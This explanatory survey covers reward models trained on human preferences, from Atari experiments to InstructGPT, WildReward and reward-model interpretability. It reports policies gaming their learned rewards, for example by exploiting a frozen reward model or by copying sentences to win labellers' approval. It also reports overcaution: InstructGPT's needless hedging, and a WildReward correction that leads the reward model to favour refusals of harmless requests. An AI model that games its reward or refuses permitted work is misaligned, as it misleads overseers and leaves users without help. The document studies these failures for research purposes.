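Fresh labels can't help with states that the policy never reaches. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added three games that are hard to explore: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In the last two, rewards are so rare that in many pairs neither clip shows anything worth rewarding. The researchers therefore started with demonstrations by an expert game tester, three to nine games' worth for each title. The policy first learned to imitate the tester and then entered the comparison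 loop, with up to 6,800 labels. In one version, the program created extra labels by pairing clips of the tester with clips of the early policy and marking the tester's as better.

The policies made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye without demonstrations. When demonstrations were added, about 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. The table gives average scores for the version with extra labels, using synthetic comparisons, for the tester, and for a similar policy trained on the true reward.

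| Game | Human tester | Policy, learned reward | Policy, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

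The policy trained on the learned reward scored higher than the policy in the last column, which received the true reward at every step, in Pong and Private Eye, and lower in the other seven games. The worst result was in Seaquest, where the policy never learned to surface the submarine for air. Running out of air ended the game, but the researchers had hidden game endings from the policy and replaced them with a small penalty, which was outweighed by the extra time for shooting.

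### Where the learned reward went wrong

Ibarz and colleagues also evaluated the reward model directly by plotting its predicted reward against the true reward, totalled over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. With synthetic labels, the two agreed reasonably well in most games, and better over the longer stretches. The size of a reward was hard to learn, because a clip worth 10 points gets the same label when compared with one worth 11 as with one worth 100. Timing was also imprecise, because a label covers 25 steps and the model can predict reward slightly before or after the event that earned it. These timing errors even out over a long game, but a policy may learn to collect the early reward without ever causing the event.

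Human labels produced a poor fit in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Breakout and Pong, people cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. Under the resulting reward, it was sometimes worth dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, people marked down clips in which the character died, which the game doesn't penalise, and the policy became passive. People also chose the wrong clip by mistake in 5–10% of comparisons. When Ibarz and colleagues added errors to the synthetic labels at that rate, performance fell little in most games but sharply in Montezuma's Revenge. The poor fit in Breakout and Pong therefore probably came less from labelling mistakes than from people wanting something other than the score.

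Ibarz and colleagues provided the clearest evidence that a reward model needs fresh labels as the policy trains. For each game, they froze the reward model from their most successful run and trained a new policy on it from scratch. This didn't help significantly in any game, even though the new policy had a fully trained reward model from the start. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policy did far worse, and its predicted reward kept rising while its game score collapsed. The reward model had learned from clips of the first policy, which didn't cover some of the new policy's behaviour.

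When the reward model kept receiving new labels during training, scores sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, but they recovered once the new behaviour appeared in the comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. This is good evidence that correct new labels stop the agent from exploiting errors in the reward model. It is weaker evidence that labels from people would do the same, because a program generated the labels in this test from the true score, whereas people can be misled by what a clip seems to show.

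Keeping people available throughout training is inconvenient, and many researchers still freeze the reward model. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a reward model on people's reasons as well as their choices, then freezes it and adds its output to the environment's reward. For language models, *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several studies suggesting that training on newly generated answers often works better than training on a fixed set, but argues that fixed sets are still worth studying.

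### Summed reward or regret

Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip". These instructions suit a formula that adds up the rewards within a clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argued that people tend to judge clips by something else, namely how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. They called this shortfall regret. Let V(s) be the largest total reward that anyone could still earn from state s. If every action has a certain outcome, then

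regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)).

Suppose a delivery van is five moves from its destination. Each move loses 1 point, picking up a coin on the road earns 1, and arriving earns 50, so the best possible total is 50 − 5 = 45. In one clip the van makes three moves towards the destination. In the other it makes three moves away from it and picks up a coin.

| Clip | Sum of rewards | V(end) | Regret |
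|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the destination | −3 | 48 | 45 − 45 = 0 |
| Away, with a coin | −2 | 42 | 45 − 40 = 5 |

The summed-reward formula predicts that people choose the van driving away 73% of the time, since σ(1) = 0.73. Knox and colleagues instead apply the same logistic function to the difference in regret, which predicts that people choose the van driving towards its destination more than 99% of the time, since σ(5) = 0.993.

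When outcomes involve luck, Knox and colleagues define regret by the quality of the decision rather than its result. Buying a lottery ticket therefore adds to a clip's regret even if the ticket wins.

The labels in the Atari study are weak evidence that people look ahead even when told not to. Ibarz and colleagues gave their contractors the same instruction to judge only what was visible, but one annotator preferred clips in which the player seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This led to what they call "reward pits", where the policy got stuck repeating fruitless behaviour instead of exploring. The summed-reward formula may have contributed, because it treats a promising position as reward already earned, and a policy can keep collecting that reward without moving forward.

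Knox and colleagues also showed that the summed-reward formula can lose information about the task, even with unlimited labels from people whose choices follow the formula exactly. In the van example, adding 2 to the reward for every move raises both clips' totals by 6, so the predicted choices don't change. But each ordinary move now has a reward of 1 instead of -1, so the best policy is to drive around forever without arriving. The problem disappears if every episode has the same length. Christiano and colleagues had removed episodes of varying length, but they did so because the way an episode ends can reveal information about the task.

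Comparisons of outcomes can also fail to show whether a risk is worth taking. Suppose a gamble pays 11 or −10 with equal chances, and refusing it pays 0. The gamble is worth taking because its average is +0.5. If the prize is 9 instead, the average is −0.5 and refusing is better. A judge who compares outcomes and never makes a mistake ranks winning above refusing and refusing above losing in both cases, so the labels are the same and can't show which policy is right. A judge who compares by regret would favour the gamble in the first case and refusing in the second. Knox and colleagues proved that regret-based preferences always contain enough information to recover the best policies.

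They taught 50 people the rules of a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid and collected 1,812 preferences from them. The average prediction loss was 0.62 with summed reward and 0.57 with regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the two formulas typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 54% and 57%, respectively. Regret describes people's choices better, but it leaves most of the variation in them unexplained. With fewer than about 100 comparisons in the training set, regret also led to near-optimal driving more often. With 180 or more, both formulas always led to near-optimal driving.

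Regret is also hard to compute. V depends on the reward, so every change to the reward model also changes the best possible behaviour, and finding that behaviour is itself a reinforcement learning problem. Knox and colleagues approximated regret using policies computed in advance, for a reward that was a weighted sum of six features. They left deep reward networks to later work. Their formula also assumes that judges can recognise the best course of action, which non-experts are less likely to do.

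### Changing how people compare

If people's choices don't follow the formula, researchers can change the formula or try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change the answers, using the same delivery game. They showed people each clip's summed reward or regret, taught them to calculate one of the two, or only reworded the question. The neutral wording was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to use summed reward, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and to encourage people to use regret, they asked which path reflected "better decision-making". The table gives the percentage of choices that each formula predicted correctly, first in a control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

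| Change | Summed reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 49 → 75 | 56 → 76 |
| Teaching people to calculate it | 54 → 76 | 69 → 75 |
| Teaching it in one game, testing in another | 60 → 86 | 73 → 73 |
| Rewording the question | 55 → 65 | 70 → 69 |

In all four control groups, regret predicted choices better than summed reward. This supports the 2022 finding but also left less room for improvement. Displaying the numbers worked well, but it requires knowing the true reward, so it is no use in practice. Rewording the question takes no extra effort and moved people towards summing rewards, though not towards regret. Teaching regret in one game did not carry over to another, and participants in that group found it harder to concentrate. The first experiment had about 40 people in each group, and the others had only 9 or 10. In the rewording experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues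 discarded the answers of 33 of 60 people, mostly to screen out those who had not understood the game.

When people's choices followed a formula more closely, the learned reward was usually better. But people who learned to sum rewards followed that formula closely, and the rewards learned from their choices still often produced poor driving. The likely cause is that the constant, which cancels out when clips have equal length, was poorly determined because too few pairs included a van that finished early. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of that kind improved the results.

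Other papers have changed the formula or the clips. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole episodes, which makes it harder to tell which action deserved the credit. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a formula from Marklund and Van Roy that adds the reward a judge expects after the clip to the reward within it. *SP3O* (2026) also considers how good the clip's last state and action are, on the grounds that regret assumes judges know too much about how the environment works. No formula has become standard, and *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats summed reward and regret as the two mainstream choices.

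The two formulas agree when both clips start in the same state and run to the end, and the outcome of every action is certain. A comparison of two complete answers to the same prompt meets these conditions, so the dispute matters little for ordinary chat models. It matters more when people judge unfinished work. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge a partial chain of reasoning by where it is likely to lead, so a reward model based only on what the chain has achieved so far represents their preferences incorrectly.

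## Reward models built on language models, from 2019

Christiano and colleagues started their Atari reward network from random weights and trained it on a few thousand comparisons of clips. This is much harder with text, because a few thousand comparisons contain far too little English for a network to learn what words mean, let alone which of two summaries distorts its source. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues therefore started from GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next token on a large collection of web pages. The network then only had to learn from the comparisons what people prefer.

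Developers make a small change to the network by replacing its output layer with a score head. In GPT-2, the output layer turns the representation into 50,257 scores, one for each token that might come next. The layers below start with their pretrained weights, which training then adjusts.

### One comparison, step by step

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and a labeller prefers the answer "Canberra" to "Sydney". This example uses a representation with two numbers instead of 1,280 to keep the arithmetic short.

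1. The program joins the prompt to each answer and runs the two texts through the network separately, using the same weights. At the last token, the representation is (1.0, 0.4) for Canberra and (0.6, 0.9) for Sydney.
2. The score head starts with random weights, say (0.5, 1.0). Canberra scores 0.9 and Sydney 1.2, so the order is wrong.
3. The Bradley–Terry formula gives Canberra a probability of σ(0.9 − 1.2), or 43%, and the loss is 0.85.
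4. The update adds a multiple of the difference between the two representations, (0.4, −0.5), to the head's weights. The multiple is the step size times 0.57, the probability that the model gave to the wrong choice. With a step size of 1, the weights become (0.73, 0.71).
5. Canberra now scores 1.01 and Sydney 1.08. The probability of the right choice has risen to 48%, and the loss has fallen to 0.73.

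In the layers below, the same update moves the representation of "Canberra" in the direction that the head scores highly and moves the representation of "Sydney" the opposite way. Real training takes far smaller steps over thousands of comparisons.

### Summaries that copied, 2019

Ziegler and colleagues showed people four texts at once and asked them to pick the best, so that people had to read the prompt only once for all four. They modeled the probability of choosing text b as exp(r_b) divided by the sum of exp(r) over the four texts. With two texts, this formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

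In their two style tasks, the policy continued a passage from a book, and people chose the happiest continuation in one and the most vividly descriptive in the other. People preferred the policy trained with about 5,000 labels to the original GPT-2 in 88% of cases for happiness and 86% for description, and using 20,000 labels did no better. The researchers suggested that such tasks need little data because a pretrained network can already learn to recognise sentiment from very few examples.

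The other two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and news articles, used 60,000 labels each. The resulting policies, which the researchers called "smart copiers", skipped greetings and other preamble, then copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% of Reddit cases and 84% of news cases.

Copying did keep the summaries truthful. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 and 29 contained only supported statements, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. But the researchers didn't believe that the copied summaries were better than the human ones. The reward model had fitted its labels, and the problem was mostly with the labels. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not told them to penalise copying, and a labeller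 in a hurry can check for copying much faster than for accuracy. When choosing among four texts, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, while agreement involving the hired labellers was between 38% and 46%. Guessing would give 25%.

A programming error showed how well a reward model could learn the instructions given to labellers. The error reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training pushed the policy towards the worst-rated text while keeping its English natural. Labellers had given very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered this only after training had finished.

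### Better labels for Reddit summaries, 2020

Ziegler and colleagues collected labels continuously while the policy trained, so bad labels often reached the reward model before anyone noticed. They recommended collecting labels in batches instead. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) took this approach at OpenAI in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* and put much more work into the labels. They trained labellers on shared examples, answered questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. Labellers had to write down what each summary seemed to mean before they read the post and compared the summaries, which exposed ambiguities that the post would have cleared up. On a subset of the comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

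The final dataset contained 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries. The reward models had 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters and started from networks already trained to write summaries by imitation. Results depended on the order of the data and the random initial weights of the score head, so the researchers trained between 3 and 10 versions of each model and kept the most accurate.

The 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on the reward model beat the human-written summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that only imitated people. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy did better still, with a win rate of about 65% even after the researchers corrected for its longer summaries. These policies copied less than GPT-2's successors did without any training on summaries, so the copying problem of 2019 had largely gone. Optimising harder against an earlier version of the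 reward model eventually made the summaries worse.

The reward model was also sensitive to meaning. When a summary swapped the roles of the people in a post, the larger model scored the original summary higher 97% of the time. It scored summaries with small improvements by human editors above the unedited versions about 83% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred the edited versions about 85% of the time. It did noticeably worse when the improvements made a summary shorter.

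### From Reddit to news

Stiennon and colleagues tested the policies and the reward models on news articles without training them further. This was a change of subject, since about two thirds of the Reddit posts concerned relationships. Labellers rated the overall quality of the policies' summaries from 1 to 7.

| Source of the news summary | Average length (characters) | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B policy, imitation of Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |
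| 6.7B policy, Reddit reward model | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B policy, imitation of news summaries | 300 | 5.40 |
| Written by people | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The policy trained with the Reddit reward model came close to one trained on news, though its summaries were little more than half as long. This is good evidence that preferences learned on Reddit transfer to news better than imitation does. Nearly matching the human summaries is not very impressive, because copying the first three sentences of the article easily beat them. These summaries were highlights from news websites, written for readers who had already seen the headline. The researchers looked at 20 cases in which labellers strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 13 the highlights left out a key point, and in 10 they added information that wasn't in the article.

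The reward model was tested on how often it chose the same summary as a labeller. The table compares this rate with how often two labellers agreed and with the rates for two simple rules, choosing the longer summary and choosing the one with the higher ROUGE score. Each row uses pairs of summaries written by a single model.

| Summaries compared | Two labellers | 6.7B reward model | Longer summary | ROUGE |
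|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 1.3B imitation model | 69% | 71% | 54% | 58% |
| Reddit, 6.7B imitation model | 71% | 70% | 57% | 57% |
| Reddit, 6.7B policy trained on the reward model | 60% | 62% | 56% | 50% |
| News, 6.7B imitation model | 67% | 67% | 62% | 55% |

On news, the reward model agreed with labellers about as often as they agreed with each other. However, always choosing the longer summary agreed with them 62% of the time, about three quarters of the way from chance (50%) to the reward model's result. The reward model did more than measure length, since it chose the longer summary only 65% of the time. Even so, the news result is weaker evidence of generalisation than the first two Reddit rows, where choosing the longer summary did much worse.

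The third row shows that a reward model is also less accurate on a trained policy's summaries, even when the posts are the same kind as before. After training, the summaries are more alike in quality, which makes them harder for both people and the reward model to rank.

### InstructGPT and labellers it had not learned from

InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, extended the method from summaries to almost any written request. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained its reward model on 33,207 prompts. OpenAI customers wrote about 80% of them, and labellers wrote the rest. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, so there were many times as many pairs as prompts.

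Those pairs overlap heavily, because in a ranking of nine each answer appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, a single pass through the data used each answer for up to eight updates, and the reward model overfitted. They solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update. The network then processed each answer only once, which also saved a lot of computing.

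InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, and the researchers used it to train policies with up to 175 billion. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable and running it took a lot of compute. The 6-billion-parameter model started from a version of GPT-3 that had been trained further on public question-answering datasets, though starting from plain GPT-3 gave similar results. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

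The labels used to train InstructGPT did not fully match what the researchers wanted. Contractors labelling the training data put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, the researchers put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which was closer to what they cared about. InstructGPT also hedged too much. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it began its answer with the claim that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The researchers had told the contractors to reward humility, and suspected that the contractors had chosen hedged answers and that the reward model had learned to score such answers highly.

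To test whether reward models generalise to other people, Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. Labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers in the training data with 72.4% accuracy and those of the other labellers with 69.6% accuracy. The drop of under three percentage points suggests that the models had mostly learned preferences that the labellers shared.

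But this was a similar group of people. All had passed the same screening test, which included agreement with the researchers' own rankings, and they worked from the same instructions. A second set of labellers, whom the researchers hired without screening, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original team did. This is encouraging, but they judged the finished policies, not the reward model. Neither test shows how well the reward model would predict the choices of the wider public.

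### What 70% accuracy can mean

An accuracy of 70% would be poor for a network that identifies animals in photographs, where nearly every label is right. With preferences, some of the apparent errors are pairs where another labeller would have preferred the option that the reward model scored higher. Two labellers agree on 73% of pairs, which puts the highest possible accuracy between 73% and 84%, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs.

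Suppose first that disagreement is spread evenly, with 84% of people preferring the same answer in every pair. Two people chosen at random would then agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), and a model that always chose the majority's answer would match a single labeller 84% of the time. InstructGPT's reward model matched labellers 72.4% of the time. It would therefore have chosen the majority's answer in about 83% of pairs, and in about 79% for labellers outside its training data, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

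Suppose instead that everyone agrees on 45% of the pairs and people split evenly on the rest. Two people again agree 73% of the time, but no model can be more than 73% accurate, because half the labels on the evenly split pairs will differ from any choice it makes. An accuracy of 72.4% would mean almost no mistakes on the pairs everyone agrees on, and 69.6% would mean getting about 93% of them right.

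The InstructGPT figures can't distinguish these cases, because most of its comparisons had only one label. The Reddit data suggest that many disagreements were mistakes. Taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers agreed with each other 65% to 80% of the time when working alone, depending on the difficulty of the pair, and about 95% of the time after discussing it. Some pairs were still hard to judge. In one, the first summary covered more of a post about wedding dresses but misstated the writer's doubts, while the second was accurate but missed the main point. Four labellers chose the first and three the second.

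Noisy labels are still useful for training. Stiennon and colleagues tried removing low-confidence labels and labels from workers who often disagreed with others. Neither change improved the reward model, and removing the low-confidence labels made it less accurate. Random mistakes tend to cancel over thousands of comparisons, but a habit that many labellers share, such as choosing longer answers, does not. Two reward models can both score 70% when one makes scattered errors on close calls and the other consistently overrates length. The second is much more dangerous to train a policy on, because the policy can raise its reward by writing more.

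### Learning from users' replies, 2026

Paying people to compare answers is slow, and a team of 40 contractors represents few of the people who use a chat model. Users also give a lot of unpaid feedback, for instance by writing "that's wrong, the function still crashes". In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on such replies from WildChat, a large public collection of conversations between people and chat models.

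Most replies contain no verdict. In a sample of 10,000, about 82% were neutral, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive, since few people stop to thank a chat model. The researchers extracted labels in four steps:

1. An open-weight OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, sorted each reply into one of five levels: rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement (such as a follow-up question on the same topic) or explicit satisfaction. It chose neutral unless there was strong evidence for another level.
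2. A program searched the neutral cases for hidden approval. If a user's message closely resembled another within two turns that had shown approval, the program relabelled the case as positive. This added about 12,310 positive labels.
3. The language model checked the negative cases for users who were complaining about a justified refusal, and corrected 572 labels.
4. The researchers discarded the remaining neutral cases, which left about 186,000 labelled answers.

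Each label belongs to a single answer, so there are no pairs to compare. WildReward numbers the four remaining levels from 1 to 4 and estimates the probabilities that an answer's level is above 1, above 2 and above 3. If these are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is the expected level, 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 2.6. For an answer labelled level 3, training raises the first two probabilities and lowers the third. This method, called ordinal regression, uses the order of the levels without assuming that the steps between them are equal.

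It also makes scores comparable between prompts, which Bradley–Terry training does not guarantee. On 948 held-out conversations, WildReward separated satisfied from dissatisfied users much better than reward models trained on preference pairs. However, WildReward had an advantage because the test labels came from much the same process as its training labels.

Results on public tests were more mixed. The 8-billion-parameter version of WildReward scored 69.7% on RM-Bench Hard, which tests whether a reward model can ignore length and style, while the best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, an older general test, it scored 86.0%, against 95.1% for the best conventional model. On a test of human preferences, both sizes of WildReward and all eight conventional models scored between 59% and 65%. WildReward's strong results are hard to attribute to the users' replies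 alone, because it was built on Qwen3, a newer language model than those behind its competitors. A fairer test would also train Qwen3 on conventional preference pairs.

Peng and colleagues isolated the effect of having many users by comparing datasets of equal size, one of which contained ten times as many people as the other. The reward model trained on more people was consistently more accurate. Extra labels could not have produced this gain, so it supports the worry about small teams of labellers.

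Users' anger had led the reward model to score refusals too low. Correcting a few hundred labels, about 0.3% of the data, raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on harmful requests, where refusing is right, from 28.5% to 90.4%. The researchers present this as a benefit, and on balance it is. But the correction also lowered accuracy on harmless requests, where answering is right, from 97.0% to 72.0%. The corrected model therefore scored a needless refusal above a helpful answer in more than a quarter of these cases.

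Finally, the researchers used WildReward to improve Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. The model generated eight answers to each prompt, and training moved it towards the answer with the highest reward and away from the one with the lowest. Its average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1% to 62.6%, compared with 60.4% when ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, scored the answers. When the answers came from the model as it was before training, the average rose only to 58.6%. The researchers did not try full reinforcement learning because it is resource-intensive and unstable, so nobody yet knows how reliable WildReward's scores remain when a model is optimised harder against them.

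## What is inside a reward model, and what it inherits from pretraining

Accuracy on held-out pairs measures how often a reward model picks the right answer, but not which properties of the answer it responds to. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) tried to find out what networks that score images respond to, using interpretability methods, which examine how a network arrives at its output.

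### Altered images

Their simplest test used an 11-by-11 grid in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for covering a goal block and 0 otherwise. The goal appears at random in one of two opposite corners. They trained a network to predict the reward from the images before and after each move, and its predictions closely matched the true reward. They then computed a saliency map, which measures how much the predicted reward changes with a small change in each pixel's brightness. The map showed that the network responded almost entirely to the later image, even though the correct rule needs both. The earlier image shows where the goal is, and the later one shows whether the agent is standing on it.

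Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had instead learned to output 0 when a goal block is visible and 1 when none is. They tested this with images that never occur in the game. When they removed the goal, the network returned about 1, although the agent had not reached a goal. When they added a second goal, it returned about 0 even when the agent had just covered one of the two, because the other was still visible.

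In a version of the game with two permanent goals, a policy trained on the wrong rule did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The network's values were wrong, but they were still slightly higher on a goal, at about 0, than elsewhere. The learned reward would fail badly if the grid contained an object that deleted the goals, because the policy would head for that object.

For Atari games, Michaud and colleagues blurred one region of the screen at a time and recorded how much the predicted reward changed. The ball mattered most in Breakout, and the score display mattered most in Seaquest. Seaquest's display updates at the moment of the reward, so the network only had to detect a change in the digits. Breakout's display updates one step too late to help. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem in 2017 by blacking out the score. When Michaud and colleagues removed the display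 from Seaquest after training the reward network, the network's predictions became much noisier. A new policy trained on those predictions still averaged 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward.

Saliency maps are therefore limited as a way to understand rewards, because they show what changes the output, and many changes in output make no difference to a policy. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the best policy, while swapping the rewards of the two best states may change what the policy does even if the numbers hardly move. Atrey et al. (2020), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested claims based on saliency maps of Atari-playing agents and concluded that the maps are better for exploring than for explaining. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) partly addresses the problem by simplifying the learned reward, without changing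 the best policy, before plotting it. Another option is to learn a readable reward from the start, such as a decision tree, but *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) notes that this can reduce performance.

### What reaches the score head

In a reward model built on a language model, the score head is a convenient place to start, because it only takes a weighted sum of the final representation. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models, uses the fact that each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total. The representation h is the final total, so the reward splits exactly into one contribution per layer:

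r = w · (input embedding) + w · (addition from layer 1) + … + w · (addition from the last layer) + b.

The same weights w can also score the running total partway through the network, skipping the remaining layers. Nadaf did this for two public reward models, each with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, using about 695 preference pairs per model. In Skywork's model, the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM, it reached that point between 64% and 78% of the way through, depending on the kind of pair.

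The layers with the largest contributions don't necessarily produce the preference. Nadaf tested this by patching, which means replacing one component's output for the preferred answer with its output for the rejected one, running the rest of the network and measuring how far the reward moves. The rank correlation between a component's contribution and its effect under patching was −0.26 for the Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM, so components with larger contributions did not tend to have larger effects. Although the sum of the contributions is exact, it doesn't show what would happen if a component were different, because later layers also read the running total and can pass on that component's influence or make up for its absence.

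### Splitting activations into features

Even the right layer is hard to read, because each of its several thousand numbers usually takes part in representing many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites these numbers as a much longer list in which nearly all entries are zero:

1. The encoder turns the activations into a strength for each of many features, typically 8 or 16 times as many as there were numbers.
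2. It keeps the K strongest features and sets the rest to zero.
3. The decoder gives each remaining feature its own direction, scaled by its strength, and adds them up to reconstruct the original activations.
4. Training reduces the squared error of the reconstruction.

Because only a few features can be active for any one text, each tends to represent something that recurs across texts. Researchers then collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and ask a person or a language model what those texts have in common.

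*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) builds such an autoencoder into the reward model. The system, SARM, keeps the lower half of a Llama 3 model's layers and puts the encoder on top. The score head takes the encoder's features directly as input, so the reward is a weighted sum of features, as it was for Abbeel and Ng in 2004. The version built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 65,536 features, of which 192 are active for any one answer. Zhang and colleagues trained the head and the lower layers on ordinary preference pairs and used GPT-4o to describe the features. The table lists five of them.

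| Feature | Label | Weight in the head (× 10⁻⁴) | A text that activated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58353 | Calculations and programming | +8.01 | The last line of a chemistry problem |
| 5500 | General advice | +7.63 | A comparison of two books, ending "Happy reading!" |
| 60427 | Ethical considerations | +7.06 | An offer to answer further questions |
| 13950 | Derogatory and offensive | −8.28 | A joke about an American, a Briton and a German in a bar |
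| 17289 | Harmful actions and advice | −8.77 | Advice to delete the logs of a hack |

The signs of the weights are sensible, but the labels make the features seem more coherent than they are. For example, an offer to answer further questions has nothing to do with ethics, and a model that rewards it may only be rewarding a stock ending. The same sentence about reusable code is listed as an example of both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that training does not guarantee features that match human concepts.

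Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of the feature most closely associated with safe answers by a constant. As expected, the scores of good answers to safety questions rose clearly, and the other scores hardly moved. This is stronger evidence than a label because it is an intervention, but the experiment only measured scores on stored answers and did not test a policy trained on the altered reward.

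Making the features readable also did not reduce accuracy here. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, compared with 71.8 for Skywork's full 8-billion-parameter model. With the smaller Llama, SARM scored 62.5 when the features were read halfway up the network, 62.9 at the last layer, and only 36.2 a quarter of the way up. Half the network can thus be enough to judge answers if training adapts it to the task, even though in Nadaf's Skywork model most of the preference appears in the score at much later layers.

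Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, left the reward model as it was and fitted an autoencoder with 16,384 features to its activations. They looked for features related to safety by adding up each feature's strength over the chosen answers (h⁺) and over the rejected ones (h⁻) in safety data, and computing

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where the constant C stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest differences from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 that received a 5. On a random sample of 500 features, people gave the same rating as GPT-4o more than 80% of the time.

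The highest-ranked feature, number 1472, has a misleading label. GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. But its score of 0.59 means it was nearly four times as strong, or more, on the chosen answers, which were supposed to be the safe ones. The feature probably responds to any discussion of a harm, including a refusal that names the harm. It is useful for predicting the reward model's choice, but someone who read only the label would expect the opposite effect.

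The 32 features did identify which training data mattered. Shi and colleagues removed the 4% of preference pairs that fitted the safety features worst and trained the reward model again. Accuracy on safety questions rose from 92.3% to 94.2% for the model with 1 billion parameters and from 94.9% to 96.5% for the one with 3 billion, while removing random pairs made little difference. Reversing the labels of a small share of the pairs that fitted best lowered safety accuracy far more than reversing random ones. These results support the features as a set, but they don't show that any single feature is named correctly.

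*RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a system to explain in words, without using features, why a reward model scored one answer above another. In one of its measures, a language model judges whether each explanation identifies a real difference between the answers and gets the direction right. The judge doesn't see the reward model's scores, so it can rate an explanation highly even if the difference described didn't affect them.

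### Scoring every possible word

A more direct way to learn which answers a reward model scores highly is to score every possible answer, which is impractical for whole sentences but feasible for single tokens. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) applied this method, called exhaustive token search, to ten leading open reward models. They gave each model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in its vocabulary as the answer. That meant about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

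In a small Gemma-based model, forms of "love", "wonder" and "hope" scored near the top, while slurs, words for violence and "pathologist" scored at the bottom. Several models also gave low scores to ordinary names for groups, such as "Jews" and "Black people", possibly as a side effect of training against harmful text. The models overvalued common words. Scores varied more among positive words than among negative ones, but this pattern reversed when the researchers changed the question to ask for the worst thing.

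The models also disagreed with each other. One developer had trained two of them on the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma scored forms of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored forms of "Freedom" highest.

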